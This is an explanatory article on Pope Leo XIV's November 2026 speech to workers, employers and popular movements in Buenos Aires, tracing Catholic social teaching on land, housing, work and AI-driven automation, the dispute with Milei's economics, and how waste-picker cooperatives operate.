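# Pope Leo XIV's November 2026 meeting with Argentine popular movements on land, housing, work and AI

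## The meeting in Buenos Aires and the teaching behind it

On 9 November 2026 Pope Leo XIV gave a speech of about fifteen minutes on work at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina, in Buenos Aires. His audience included employers, trade unionists, academics and members of popular movements, which are organisations in which poor and informal workers, such as waste pickers, small farmers and slum residents, act for themselves. Leo went through the main principles of Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on the economy, work and politics. He also took up the call for "land, housing and work" that his predecessor Francis had shared with the popular movements, and warned that AI and unregulated automation could put many jobs at risk.

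Leo, who became pope in May 2025 after Francis's death, was on the fourth day of a journey to Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November, and his second day in Argentina. Earlier that day he had celebrated Mass in the capital's Palermo district. *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (Lejtman, 2026) put the crowd there at more than two million. The next day he celebrated Mass in Córdoba.

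The afternoon meeting brought together a wider group than the popular movements. In *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*, the Vatican's text of the speech, Leo XIV (2026) greeted workers and employers, members of unions and of popular movements, and the university's teachers. That text is headed "Meeting with the World of Work", but the Holy See Press Office used a longer title, which Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* lists as "Meeting with Social Movements and the World of Work". Francis made his best-known appeals for land, housing and work at gatherings of the movements themselves. Leo repeated the three words to an audience that also included company owners and union leaders, and he asked something of each group.

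### Who was in the hall

The university's campus in Puerto Madero, a district of converted docks and expensive towers, is named after Francis. Its auditorium, in the San José building, is named after John Paul II. According to Lejtman, the hall was full more than an hour before Leo arrived, and at one point the whole audience sang *Zamba para olvidarte*, an Argentine folk classic. Leo was late because he had been meeting people who had suffered sexual abuse in the Church, the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress reported in *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*.

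Jorge García Cuerva, archbishop of Buenos Aires and grand chancellor of the university, welcomed him with a short "make yourself at home". Dante Braida, bishop of La Rioja, spoke next and described the people present: figures from the world of work, members of social movements, academics. (Lejtman makes Braida president of the Argentine bishops' conference. In his greeting Leo thanked the president of the bishops' commission for social ministry, which is the smaller post.)

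The attendance figure is slightly uncertain. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) reports more than 700 people, while Kathpress and El Litoral's *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (2026) both report about a thousand. The two figures are, strictly speaking, compatible, and the difference doesn't affect how the speech is interpreted. El Litoral lists owners of large, medium-sized and small companies among the guests.

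A delegation from UTEP, the union of workers in the popular economy, represented the popular movements. The popular economy is the work that people outside formal employment create for themselves, often in cooperatives. Urban recyclers and CONINAGRO, a confederation of farming cooperatives, also attended, according to El Ciudadano's *León XIV* (2026). According to iProfesional's *León XIV en la UCA* (2026), the organisers chose the guests because they wanted unions and employers, who have long opposed each other in Argentina, to talk and look for common ground during an economic crisis. That explanation fits what Leo went on to say about conflict and polarisation.

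Leo heard testimonies before he spoke. Diario Panorama's *Del empresario a la cartonera* (2026) lists five, from a businessman, a trade unionist, an urban recycler, an indigenous community leader and a teacher. Perfil's *Empleo, salarios y dignidad* (2026) lists only four, omitting the trade unionist, but Minuto Uno's *Los cinco testimonios que escuchó León XIV* (2026) also lists five, so the higher count is probably right. The speakers talked about low pay, the difficulty of finding and keeping work, rights and dignity.

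The recycler was Verónica San Martín, who heads the cooperative Recicladores Unidos in La Plata and two neighbouring towns, Berisso and Ensenada. She is a *cartonera*, one of the Argentine waste pickers who collect and sell cardboard and other recyclable material. In a letter she read to Leo, she described her work, saying that people discarded by the system had found a way to subsist in what others discarded, according to Diario Popular's *Quién es la cartonera que leyó una carta al Papa*. Her wording is close to the way Francis spoke about the poor.

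### The political setting

The Associated Press report *Pope Leo arrives in Argentina* (PBS News, 2026) called Argentina by far the most politically delicate of the three stops, for two reasons that bear on the speech.

Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio, had been archbishop of Buenos Aires until his election in 2013. In twelve years as pope he never went back to Argentina, though many Argentines waited for him to visit. When his successor Leo came, people were going to hear whatever he said there about Francis's favourite themes as a statement about Francis.

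The other was President Javier Milei, a libertarian economist who took office in December 2023 and has made deep cuts in public spending. On Sunday 8 November, the day he landed, Leo spoke at the Palacio Libertad to representatives of government and Church, with Milei present. He said that the economy must serve the person. Argentines immediately began to argue about this statement. He repeated it at the university on Monday, and Kathpress reported loud applause both times.

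Diario Junio found that the principles in Leo's speech contrast with much of the Milei government's economic policy, which is a fair description. But the teaching was not new. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council wrote in *Gaudium et spes* in 1965 that the human being is the source, centre and purpose of economic life, and Leo used nearly the same formula on Monday. A year earlier, he had written to Argentine manufacturers that the economy is not an end in itself. A pope can say this in any country, but in Argentina in 2026 it bears on a current dispute, and Leo, who said it twice in two days, must have known that.

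The state of the labour market sharpened the dispute. Correo's *Privar a una persona del trabajo es herir su dignidad* (2026) set the speech beside a report by CEPA, an Argentine economic research centre, which counted 465,811 registered private-sector jobs lost under Milei. The figure leaves out the *cartoneros* and everyone else who works without a contract, so it doesn't show how people in San Martín's position have fared. It also includes jobs lost for any reason, so it doesn't measure the effect of automation. Still, much of Leo's audience will have had numbers of this kind in mind when he spoke about unemployment that afternoon.

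### *Rerum novarum* and the name Leo

Catholic social teaching, as a distinct body of doctrine, is usually dated from 15 May 1891, when Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum* ("Of new things"). It was the first social encyclical; an encyclical is a long teaching letter from a pope and among the most authoritative documents he issues. Machines were changing production all over Europe, and workers and owners were in conflict. The Vatican City State's *Magistral Lecture of the President of the Governorate* calls the letter the "Magna Charta" of the Church's social teaching. Leo XIV summarised it in a message to the Industrial Union of Argentina, the country's largest association of manufacturers, for its conference of 13 November 2025, almost exactly a year before the Buenos Aires meeting. Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Businesses must pursue workers’ good along with profit, pope says* quotes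 his summary. He said Leo XIII insisted that employers may not grind people down with excessive labour until their minds and bodies give out, and held that workers have a right to a just wage and a right to form unions or other associations. Leo XIV (2025) also wished the manufacturers an industry that is "innovative, competitive and, above all, humane".

He took his papal name from the author of that letter. On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals his main reason was that Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution. The Church, he said, now has to bring its social teaching to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which pose new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. (The passage is on the Catholic Diocese of Armidale's *Holy Father* page.) AI was thus part of his programme from the first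 days of his pontificate, well before the Buenos Aires trip was planned. His first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI and is dated 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. He cited his encyclical repeatedly at the university.

The parallel with 1891 is a historical claim as well as a tribute, and it is open to question. Leo XIII wrote when factories had been running for decades and the damage to workers was plain. Leo XIV is speaking much earlier in the process, if it is the same process, so his warning about jobs rests more on a forecast than Leo XIII's did.

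### The speech, step by step

Leo arranged the speech around five standard principles of Catholic social teaching: human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods, solidarity and subsidiarity.

Leo began with the music he had just heard. He said that work invites people to take part in what God is doing, just as music lifts the soul above everyday life. He drew on *Laborem exercens*, the 1981 encyclical on work in which John Paul II wrote that human beings share in the Creator's activity through their labour and carry it further. Leo concluded that work is not "an instrument of conflict" and that everyone builds up society by contributing to it.

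He then said that the structure of work is changing, that the planet's resources are being used up irresponsibly, and that where a few people dominate, work turns into exploitation and workers count only for their efficiency. He drew on Francis's "integral ecology", the idea that care for nature and care for people belong together, so technical development has to respect the limits of ecosystems. Quoting *Magnifica humanitas*, he said that a gain in well-being for some is not real progress if it degrades ecosystems, shifts burdens to the most vulnerable communities or endangers future generations.

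Leo then turned to *human dignity*, which he called the first and most fundamental of the principles. Dignity in this sense is the worth a person has simply as a person, whatever he or she produces. Leo said that people create economic life and are its purpose, so the economy has to serve them. He admitted that this "may seem theoretical". To show that it isn't, he pointed to Leo XIII, who had looked for a balance between the principles of economics, the interests of business and the needs of workers and their families, as Diario Panorama's *El papa León XIV defendió la justicia social en la UCA* (2026) recounts. He called unemployment "a genuine drama" for those who suffer it, because it wounds their dignity as well as costing them an income. Access to work, he said, must remain a priority of public policy and a test of any model of development.

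Leo then turned to the *common good*, the social conditions that allow people, singly and in groups, to flourish. It differs from the total of everybody's private gains, which can rise while some people get nothing. Leo said that pursuing the common good means overcoming "sterile individualism" and "corporatist utilitarianism". The first phrase is familiar from many papal texts, but the second is more pointed for this audience because Argentines call unions and business chambers "corporatist" when each fights only for its own members. Leo wanted growth to become what he called integral human development, meaning development of the whole person and of every person.

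Leo then turned to property. According to the *universal destination of goods*, the earth's goods are meant for everyone, and this limits private property. Leo affirmed that the Church recognises and defends the right to own things, and added that this right always carries a "social mortgage", an image that comes from John Paul II. A man with a mortgage owns his house and may live in it or sell it, but someone else has a claim on it. In Leo's use, that claim belongs to the rest of humanity, including people not yet born. He said that owners are custodians of a legacy, not its absolute masters.

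News reports give the passages that follow in different orders. In Kathpress's report, AI comes next. Leo described the threat to jobs, said that technology must always be subordinate to ethics, and said that an algorithm can't replace human discernment or the worth of a worker's presence and effort. He called on governments to prevent new exclusion, with stable policies for full employment. According to El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), which reprints the Vatican's news report, he also asked that economy, market and state work together for a fair redistribution of opportunities.

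The two remaining principles are *solidarity* and *subsidiarity*. Solidarity is a lasting commitment to the good of others, based on people's responsibility for one another, rather than a passing feeling of sympathy. Leo asked for solidarity that is "effective". Subsidiarity means that larger bodies should support smaller bodies and not take over what the smaller ones can do themselves. Benedict XVI explained in *Caritas in veritate* (2009) that each principle needs the other, because subsidiarity alone leads to everyone looking after their own, while solidarity alone leads to a paternalism that humiliates the people it helps.

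Nearly everyone in the Argentine argument could agree with some part of Leo's account of subsidiarity. The state does not have to do everything itself, he said. Its job is to help families, local authorities, social groups and movements to act. A supporter of Milei could agree with that. But Leo also wanted the state to keep its power to regulate for the common good and to take on tasks that smaller bodies cannot manage. People often cite subsidiarity as an argument for small government, but Leo also applied it to business. Neither the state "nor the large corporations", he said, should absorb the initiatives and abilities of local communities.

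His examples were the popular movements and informal workers such as *cartoneros*, peasant farmers and artisans. He said that they organise from below rather than wait for help from the state, and that by demanding inclusion they stand up for land, housing and work, which Francis had often named as requirements of social justice. He also mentioned work that people tend to overlook, such as housework, the unpaid care of children in the poorest neighbourhoods and the long days of farm labour.

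He told employers that they have a noble task and often risk their own wealth to create jobs. But he said that a firm that measures success only by profit becomes "a structure of sin", an arrangement that keeps producing injustice, in this case exclusion. He offered as a model Enrique Shaw (1921–1962), an Argentine Catholic businessman who helped found the university where they were meeting and whose beatification process is under way. He called unions indispensable when they defend people without a voice, and told them to reach out to precarious and informal workers, who are mostly not their members.

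Near the end, Leo addressed Argentina as a whole and called for "social friendship", Francis's phrase for goodwill among citizens who disagree, as the way out of polarisation. He then named the five principles again and left them to his listeners as "a task to be undertaken", so that together they might build what he called the civilisation of love. He ended with words from the Gospel of John about bearing fruit that will last. The audience stood to applaud, and he left for an interreligious meeting, taking a new poncho with the papal coat of arms on it.

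## Land, housing and work as requirements of social justice

Poor people's organisations were demanding land, housing and work before any pope supported these demands. Argentines call them the three Ts, from the Spanish *tierra, techo y trabajo* (*techo* literally means "roof"). On 28 October 2014 Francis received the delegates of the first World Meeting of Popular Movements in the Vatican and told them that land, housing and work were "sacred rights". He said that claiming them was not odd, because this was the Church's social teaching, though some people called him a communist when he talked about it.

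### What the three words ask for

*Land* meant farmland for the people who work it. Francis said that land grabbing, deforestation, the appropriation of water and harmful pesticides were driving small farmers off their land. He thought they lost a way of life as well as an income. He also blamed food speculators for hunger. He said, citing the Vatican's handbook of social doctrine, that land reform is a moral obligation in some countries.

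*Housing* meant a home for every family and a neighbourhood around it. Francis described cities where towers and shopping centres went up while families slept in the street and bulldozers flattened slums. He opposed both demolishing poor districts and neglecting them. He wanted cities to integrate slums by bringing services to them and treating the people there as residents.

*Work* is the least obvious of the three demands, because waste pickers already work, often for longer hours than office employees. Francis asked for work with rights. He said everyone who works, with or without a formal wage, should have decent pay, social security and a pension, and he named *cartoneros*, street vendors, seamstresses and peasants among those who have none of these. He argued that informal work without protection results from choosing an economic system that puts profit above people, and is not a fact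 of nature.

He repeated the formula for the rest of his life. At the second world meeting, in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia, in July 2015, he said again that land, housing and work were sacred rights and worth fighting for. In Rome in November 2016, he compared the sums that governments quickly find for a failing bank with the little they find for people in misery. In a video message for the fourth meeting, in October 2021, he also proposed specific policies, including a basic income.

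Francis last discussed land, housing and work at length on 20 September 2024, when the movements marked ten years since the first meeting. The phrase "sacred rights" was also ten years old, but *Encuentro de los Movimientos Populares* (Francis, 2024) tied it more closely to social justice. He said that governments need rational and fair policies that secure social justice "so that everyone has land, housing and work", along with a just wage and adequate social rights. Without such policies, he expected violence. He described poor districts without water, sewers, lighting, pavements or parks, and countryside where the land is badly distributed and family farms get no steady support. Organised crime grows in these places, he said, because misery has prepared the soil for it.

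Francis told political leaders that they were failing to enforce rights already written into constitutions and United Nations texts. For Argentina this is largely accurate. Article 14 bis of its constitution promises workers fair conditions and families access to decent housing, and the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights also covers work and housing. But the covenant contains no right to land, and the 2018 UN declaration that recognises one for peasants is not legally binding.

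### Leo's first meeting with the movements

Leo met the movements for the first time on 23 October 2025, five months after his election. In *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the World Meeting* (2025), he credited Francis with the words "land, housing and work are sacred rights" and repeated them. He added, as Francis had in Bolivia, that these rights are worth fighting for, and told the delegates "I am with you!"

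Leo also made his own argument from the title *Rerum novarum*. He said that whether something counts as a "new thing" depends on where one stands. A person with savings and a comfortable house takes land, housing and work for granted and finds novelty in expensive phones or cryptocurrencies, while people on the outskirts still lack all three. Leo wanted to judge what is new from the outskirts, and he thought the movements' call for land, housing and work deserved a whole chapter in Christian thought about the excluded. He pointed out that Leo XIII had written about the condition of workers and hardly at all about the machines.

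Leo raised some issues more recent than Francis's 2014 list. He said that peasants and indigenous peoples lose their land when it turns to desert, and that the poorest lose their houses in floods and have nowhere else to go. He also spoke of the competition among large powers and companies to extract lithium from poor countries. Francis had said in 2024 that colonialism in his native Argentina "is called lithium". Leo observed that trade unions represent an ever smaller share of workers. He said that neither unions nor employers' associations, states or international bodies seemed able to cope, so the movements had to help fill the gap, and that what they had already built could become "new public policies and social rights".

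The delegates had walked to the Vatican from Spin Time, which Leo called a social centre. Squatters occupied the former public office building in Rome more than a decade ago, and several hundred people live there. Leo said nothing about the legality of the occupation, but by praising a march that began there, he took sides a little in a dispute over what an owner may do with an empty building while other people are homeless.

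### A right, a requirement and a measure

In Buenos Aires a year later, Leo made the point less directly. He said that the movements plead for land, housing and work, and that Francis had often called these a requirement of social justice. Leo clearly approved of both the plea and Francis's judgement.

Journalists shortened Leo's message. Gestión's *León XIV pide para Argentina las “tres T” de justicia social* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Leo himself asked for the three Ts for Argentina. *Papa Leone* (2026), in the Italian Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana, has a headline that presents land, home and work "as the measure of social justice", but "measure" is the magazine's word and changes the claim.

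If a family has a right to housing, someone owes them housing, and they are wronged if they don't get it. Calling the right "sacred" adds that no government granted it, so no government can cancel it. But it is hard to say who owes the housing. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has raised this objection to welfare rights in general, arguing that until some institution has the duty to provide food or shelter, people who lack them have nobody in particular to claim against. Francis said in 2024 that the duty falls on the state, because political leaders must enforce the rights listed in their own constitutions.

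A *requirement* is a necessary condition. If social justice requires housing for all, then a society where many people have none is unjust, however well it does otherwise. But that need not give any individual a claim to housing. Justice also requires a country to have enough honest judges, for example, but an individual can't demand to be given one. Someone who accepts that people have a right to housing will normally accept the requirement too, but someone can accept the requirement without accepting the right. Leo's wording in Buenos Aires is therefore weaker than the language of rights.

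If land, housing and work were a *measure* of social justice, one could say that Argentina is more just than it was five years ago, or less just than Uruguay. Such comparisons would require figures, such as the number of families without secure title or workers without a pension. The word "measure" would also suggest that little else counts toward justice. Leo's phrase doesn't suggest this, and a country that housed and employed everybody could still be unjust if it jailed its critics.

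Leo's other statements give the magazine's word some support. On 16 September 2026 he asked people to judge political projects by human dignity, social justice and the common good, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV pide evaluar los proyectos políticos según la dignidad humana* (2026). In *La fe y la vida social, política y económica*, published four days before the speech, Leo (2026) wrote that faith offers "criteria of discernment" for economic and political life. But the September remark treats social justice as one of the standards for judging projects, and the only test he proposed at the university was access to work.

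Leo's shift from "sacred rights" in 2025 to "requirements" in 2026 was probably not a retreat. He withdrew nothing, and Francis had used both kinds of language in a single address. Leo was also speaking to company owners, many of whom would more readily accept that a just society needs jobs and homes than that someone has a sacred right to a piece of their land.

### The argument about property

Behind all three wordings is an argument about who owns the earth. Leo gave its conclusion in Buenos Aires when he said that property carries a "social mortgage". Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

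1. The earth and its resources were there before any owner, and God meant them for everyone's use.
2. Everyone therefore has a claim to enough of them to live decently, and this claim comes before any particular system of ownership.
3. Private property is legitimate because it serves that purpose. People take better care of what is theirs, quarrel less over it and gain some independence.
4. Owners therefore have obligations to people who own nothing, and the law may regulate property when it stops serving its purpose.
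5. A society that could give everyone access to land, housing and work, and leaves many people without, fails to honour the claim in (2).
6. To that extent it is unjust.

Thomas Aquinas set out most of (3) in the thirteenth century, and he concluded from (2) that a person in urgent need who takes what he needs from another's surplus does not steal. Francis said in Bolivia that the universal destination of goods is a reality that comes before private property. In his encyclical *Fratelli tutti* (2020), he called ownership a secondary natural right, derived from that principle. In 2024 he asked billionaires to share their wealth, and not as alms, because all goods come from creation and have "a universal destination".

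The argument doesn't require belief in God, since an atheist can start from the fact that nobody made the land. John Locke, whom libertarians claim as an ancestor, also held that the earth first belonged to mankind in common. He thought people could come to own parts of it by working on them, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others.

The argument is much stronger for land than for housing or work. Land is a gift of nature, and when one family holds more of it, another has less. But somebody has to build a house, using labour and materials that belong to particular people, and a job exists only if another person offers it or a customer wants what the worker makes. In *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II extended the claim on the earth's goods to work by arguing that the means of production are themselves nature plus the accumulated labour of earlier generations, and that people may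 own them only if those means serve labour. An owner who shuts others out from tools, capital and materials is then like a landlord who fences off common land. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because it establishes that nobody should be shut out without showing that enough paid work will exist.

(4) does not specify a policy either. Argentina tried one in 2018, when its Congress declared the land under more than four thousand registered slums open to expropriation, so that the state could compensate the owners and give the residents title. That law put the social mortgage into legal form. Leo has also recommended a way for poor people to acquire land without taking it from anyone, although employers would pay more. In his 2025 message to Argentine manufacturers, quoted in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Leone XIV agli industriali*, he asked for wages that let workers support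 a family and also "aspire to a small property". The idea comes from Leo XIII, who wanted as many workers as possible to become owners.

### Milei's objection

President Milei rejects both the conclusion and the language of social justice. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he called social justice inherently unjust because it is violent. He argued that the state funds it through taxes, which people don't pay voluntarily, so higher taxes mean more coercion and less freedom. He also said that its advocates treat wealth as a cake of fixed size to be divided differently, whereas entrepreneurs create wealth by discovering what people want. If their gains are taken away, he argued, they stop making those discoveries and everyone becomes poorer.

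Milei had been ruder before he took office. In a September 2023 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said social justice meant stealing the fruit of one person's work to give it to another, and reminded Francis of the commandment against theft. He apologised to Francis for his insults when they met in Rome in February 2024, and the two men embraced. His tone towards critics hasn't softened much since. In August 2026, around the feast of Saint Cajetan, the patron saint of work, he told Argentines "I am not going to engage in populism", according to Crux's *Argentines pray that Pope Leo's visit alleviates their economic stress* (2026). He said he would do what was right, and that voters who wanted populism could find it elsewhere.

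Philosophers have argued both points more carefully. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on by free consent, even if some end up with ranches and others with nothing. On that view (5) is a mistake, because the result alone can't show an injustice. Friedrich Hayek objected to the phrase "social justice" itself. He held that only people can act justly or unjustly, and that nobody decides how a market distributes income, so the outcome can't be called unjust.

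A Catholic can answer the charge of theft from the same commandment, since the Church's Catechism discusses the universal destination of goods under "You shall not steal". If others already have a claim on part of what I own, a tax that meets their claim collects a debt and isn't theft. That is a good answer for anyone who accepts (2), but for anyone who doesn't, it assumes what it should prove, and the dispute is again about whether people have a claim on the earth's goods before anyone owns them.

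Francis had another reply, which I find better because it relies on a principle Nozick accepted, that past injustice in how people came to hold property should be repaired. In 2024 Francis said that great fortunes often have little to do with merit and come from rents, inheritance, exploitation, speculation, tax evasion or crime. He then mentioned Julio Argentino Roca, the general and later president whose army drove indigenous peoples from the pampas and Patagonia around 1880. The state passed much of that land to a small number of owners. A strict libertarian who traced Argentine land titles back would soon reach Roca's conquest. This argument applies to land, however, and does much less to justify taxing a software company.

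The Church responds to Hayek that people write the laws of property, inheritance and labour and could write them differently. Popes since John Paul II have called unjust laws of this kind "structures of sin", a phrase Leo applied to firms.

Milei could still find support in the tradition. In *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII defended private property as inviolable and wrote that giving one's surplus to the poor is, "save in extreme cases", a duty of charity, which human law does not enforce. Later popes treated much of this duty as a matter of justice. Defenders of the change argue that Leo XIII's exception already made extreme need a matter of justice, and that a family sleeping in the street is in extreme need. I think they are right about the family, but the argument applies less clearly to a man who has a room and irregular work but no pension, for whom Francis also claimed a sacred right.

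According to INDEC, Argentina's statistics institute, the poverty rate rose from about 42% in the second half of 2023 to 53% in the first half of 2024, as Milei's cuts took hold, then fell to about 32% in the first half of 2025. Anyone who calls his programme simply a war on the poor has to explain that fall. But the fall doesn't mean the movements' demands have been met, because the poverty line measures income, and a family can rise above it without land, title or a contract. CEPA's count of registered private jobs fell during Milei's presidency, and early in 2024 the government cut the fund for improving registered slums almost to nothing. Whether Argentina has become more just since 2023 therefore depends a great deal on the measure.

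Neuquén al Instante's *Tierra, techo y trabajo* (2026) reports that Milei's government tried to give Leo's speech a milder interpretation. The government did not repeat the Davos argument after the speech. Softening his message was easier because Leo had defended both private ownership and limits on it. Diario Lateral's *León XIV y una defensa encendida de la doctrina social* (2026) highlighted "the social value of private property" alongside the three Ts, and the government's supporters and opponents could each emphasize the part they liked.

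### Whether Leo corrects Francis

Argentines were arguing about this before Leo arrived. On the eve of the speech, the Buenos Aires daily *La Nación* published *Del pueblo fiel al bien común* (Cabot, 2026). Cabot wrote that Leo's encyclical keeps Francis's social vocabulary, including the three Ts, but shifts its emphasis, in the title's words, from the faithful people to the common good. The article also refers to what Leo "corrects".

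Francis used "the people" as a technical term. He came out of an Argentine school of theology that treats the poor and their shared faith as a source of wisdom and as an actor in history. He drew heavily on this idea in his 2024 address, saying that the movements had refused to be docile victims and had become protagonists of history, and that there was no ideology in this, only "the people". He presented the rich mostly as opponents. He said that many of them block social justice out of greed and use theory to justify it, and that things will get harder if the movements don't shout and fight.

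Leo's speech in Buenos Aires has a different emphasis. Its key term is the common good, and it gives employers and unions a role alongside the movements. He also spoke about a wider range of people during the journey. *León XIV, en la Argentina* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación, quotes him on families living with uncertainty, old people who helped build the country, and people who have a job but still can't cover their household's needs. Leo seems to be responding to Francis's 2024 apology for saying too little about the middle class.

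Leo shifted the emphasis, but "correct" seems too strong a word, because I can't find anything Francis taught on land, housing and work that Leo denies. In October 2025 Leo called them sacred rights and quoted the same passage from *Evangelii gaudium* (2013) that Francis had quoted in 2024, in which Francis rejects the absolute autonomy of markets and calls inequality the root of social ills. Leo also wished the movements "perseverance in the struggle". He said that the movements act from love even before they act from the demands of justice. I don't read this as a softening, because Francis had said in 2024 that nobody can understand social justice without love.

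Much of the contrast between Leo and Francis comes from comparing different occasions. Leo sounded very like Francis when he addressed the movements alone. Francis sounded rather like Leo when he spoke to a mixed audience at a Genoa steel plant in May 2017, where he took questions from an employer, workers and an unemployed woman, and told them that there is no good economy without good entrepreneurs. Even among the movements in 2024, Francis said it was only fair to recognise that employers create jobs. In Buenos Aires, Leo brought the movements and their demand for land, housing and work into the kind of meeting Francis had held in Genoa. In practice, this means that delegates put the demand to company owners, who have to answer it, instead of repeating it only to each other.

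Leo's message changed at least as much between 2025 and 2026. In Rome he had said that unions and employers' associations seemed unable to deal with exclusion. Thirteen months later he gave both of them tasks. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought it discourteous and useless to repeat the criticism to a hall full of trade unionists.

Other critics also see a break with Francis, but mostly on different matters. InfoVaticana's *El giro silencioso de León XIV* (2026), on a conservative Catholic site, relays Álex del Rosal's description of Leo as a "corrector" of the way Francis governed the Church. From the left, Soriano (2026), in *De Francisco a León XIV*, called the new pope a clear step backwards in both social policy and doctrine. That was in June, before the Argentine journey, and the charge on social policy is harder to sustain after Buenos Aires. Leo cited Francis about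 a dozen times there, by Bastante's count in *León XIV reivindica, ante los Movimientos Populares, las tres ‘T’*. Moreno (2026), in *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social*, noted that the citations included two of Francis's most politically charged encyclicals. Citations alone don't prove continuity, but the movements had the most to lose from a correction, and Montiel (2026), in *El legado de Francisco*, reported that their representatives in the hall celebrated how forcefully Leo had backed them. McLellan (2026), in *In Francis' hometown, Pope Leo builds on late pope's social justice message*, wrote that Leo's words echoed what he had been saying since his election and gained their resonance from the city.

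Francis and Leo have differed in what they ask for, and the difference may become important. In 2024 Francis welcomed the idea of higher taxes on billionaires and urged the movements to keep pestering politicians, like the widow in the Gospel who wears out the judge. In Buenos Aires Leo asked for a fair redistribution of *opportunities*, which a libertarian can accept far more easily. But in October 2025 Leo had quoted Benedict XVI on the chance of a "large-scale redistribution of wealth" across the world, so he has not ruled out higher taxes on billionaires.

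## Popular movements and workers outside formal employment

Many of the organisations demanding land, housing and work grew out of Argentina's economic collapse in 2001. That December the government froze bank deposits and then defaulted on its debt, and by the following May more than one worker in five was unemployed. The Dialog's *During Argentina visit, Pope Leo highlights dignity of work* (2026) describes Mirta Franco Godoy, who had seven people to feed and needed work quickly. Her family had got by on odd jobs such as tailoring and sewing.

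Tens of thousands of people in similar trouble began collecting cardboard in the streets of Buenos Aires. The devaluation of January 2002 had made imported paper pulp expensive, so paper mills started buying the cardboard that residents threw away.

### Who these workers are

Leo named *cartoneros*, peasant farmers and artisans, who work under quite different conditions. A *cartonero* sells to a dealer or a mill and has no boss. Many of the small farmers who grow vegetables around La Plata rent a few hectares by the year and sell to whichever buyer comes with a truck, so they bear the risk of a poor harvest or a low price. Artisans make goods at home and sell them at fairs. Many seamstresses, unlike artisans, sew by the piece for a workshop that supplies a clothing brand, and are in practice employees, though not on paper.

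Care workers are harder to classify. Women run most of the soup kitchens and nurseries in poor districts, usually for little or no pay, and the movements insist that this is work and deserves a wage. Soledad Cuellar, one of the five people who spoke before Leo, supports people with addictions in the Ava Guaraní community at Pichanal, in the northern province of Salta. According to Perfil, she told him that nobody gets out of an addiction alone, and that work means knowing you have something to give. Domestic workers do have an employer, but about three in four work off the books.

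*Informal employment* and the *popular economy* overlap but are not the same. Informal employment is defined by legal status, so it includes both a maid whose employer pays no pension contributions and an unregistered accountant. The popular economy covers people who had to invent their own jobs. A waste picker in a registered cooperative belongs to it even though part of her work is now formal.

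The statistics institute INDEC put informal employment at about 43% of all employed people in the second quarter of 2025, up from just under 42% a year earlier. That is nearly six million people in the 31 urban areas that INDEC's household survey covers. The survey leaves out most of the countryside, and so most peasant farmers.

The best source on the popular economy is a national register that the previous government opened in 2020, in which workers enrolled themselves. In April 2022 it held about 3.5 million people, nearly six in ten of them women. The largest group worked in personal services and trades, followed by community work such as soup kitchens, while recyclers were a small minority. The figure is old and gives only an order of magnitude. Some people who barely worked may have enrolled because it could help them get benefits, and others are missing because they never heard of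 the register. Adding the total to INDEC's figure would count many people twice.

### A waste-picker cooperative, from the street to the mill

Verónica San Martín's cooperative, Recicladores Unidos, has more than 200 workers. She told Leo that *cartoneros* are often treated as criminals in the street, and that their carts and tools are seized. A collector whose cart is seized loses the day's material and the means of earning money the next day. The cooperative also takes in people who are recovering from addiction or leaving prison, whom few employers will hire.

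Cooperatives differ in the details, but in the larger ones around Buenos Aires the work usually goes like this:

1. Each collector has a fixed route and walks it with a cart or a very large sack. Shops, offices and caretakers on the route learn to set aside clean cardboard, paper and bottles for that person.
2. A truck picks up the full sacks and takes them to a depot, so that nobody has to haul 150 kilos across the city or take it home to sort.
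3. At the depot, members weigh each sack and write the weight down against the collector's name.
4. Other members sort the material on a table or conveyor belt. They separate white paper from newsprint and clear plastic bottles from green ones, because a mixed load sells for much less. Wet or dirty material goes to the dump.
5. They press each material into bales and store the bales until they have a truckload.
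6. The cooperative sells the load to a paper mill or a plastics recycler.
7. It deducts its costs and divides the rest. Some cooperatives pay collectors by weight and sorters by the hour, while others pool the money.

A cooperative gains by bypassing the dealer who buys loose material from individual collectors. In an invented example, a dealer pays 100 pesos a kilo for loose cardboard, so a collector with a tonne earns 100,000 pesos. A mill pays 160 pesos a kilo for the same cardboard sorted and baled, but buys it only by the truckload. If the truck, press and depot cost the cooperative 40,000 pesos per tonne, it has 120,000 pesos left to pay its members, a fifth more than the dealer pays.

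If every price fell by a quarter, the mill would pay 120,000 pesos for the tonne. Costs would stay at 40,000, leaving the members 80,000, a third less than before. They would still earn slightly more than the 75,000 the dealer would pay, but would lose most of their advantage. Something similar happened in 2024, when recession cut demand for packaging and the price of cardboard collapsed.

Many cooperatives therefore look for a second income that doesn't depend on the price of cardboard. The city is the obvious source, since it doesn't have to bury the waste they recover. The city of Buenos Aires has contracts with about a dozen cooperatives, which collect recyclable waste in assigned zones. It provides trucks and depots and pays the collectors a monthly sum on top of what they earn from sales. Members of the movements also won nurseries, so parents no longer take small children on the cart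 at night.

A military-era ordinance made waste picking illegal in the capital in 1977, and the city legislature lifted the ban in 2002. That same year Mauricio Macri, a businessman preparing to run for mayor, said that taking rubbish was theft and that he would jail people for it. He became mayor in 2007, and his administration later brought the cooperatives into the city's waste service.

### Active subsidiarity

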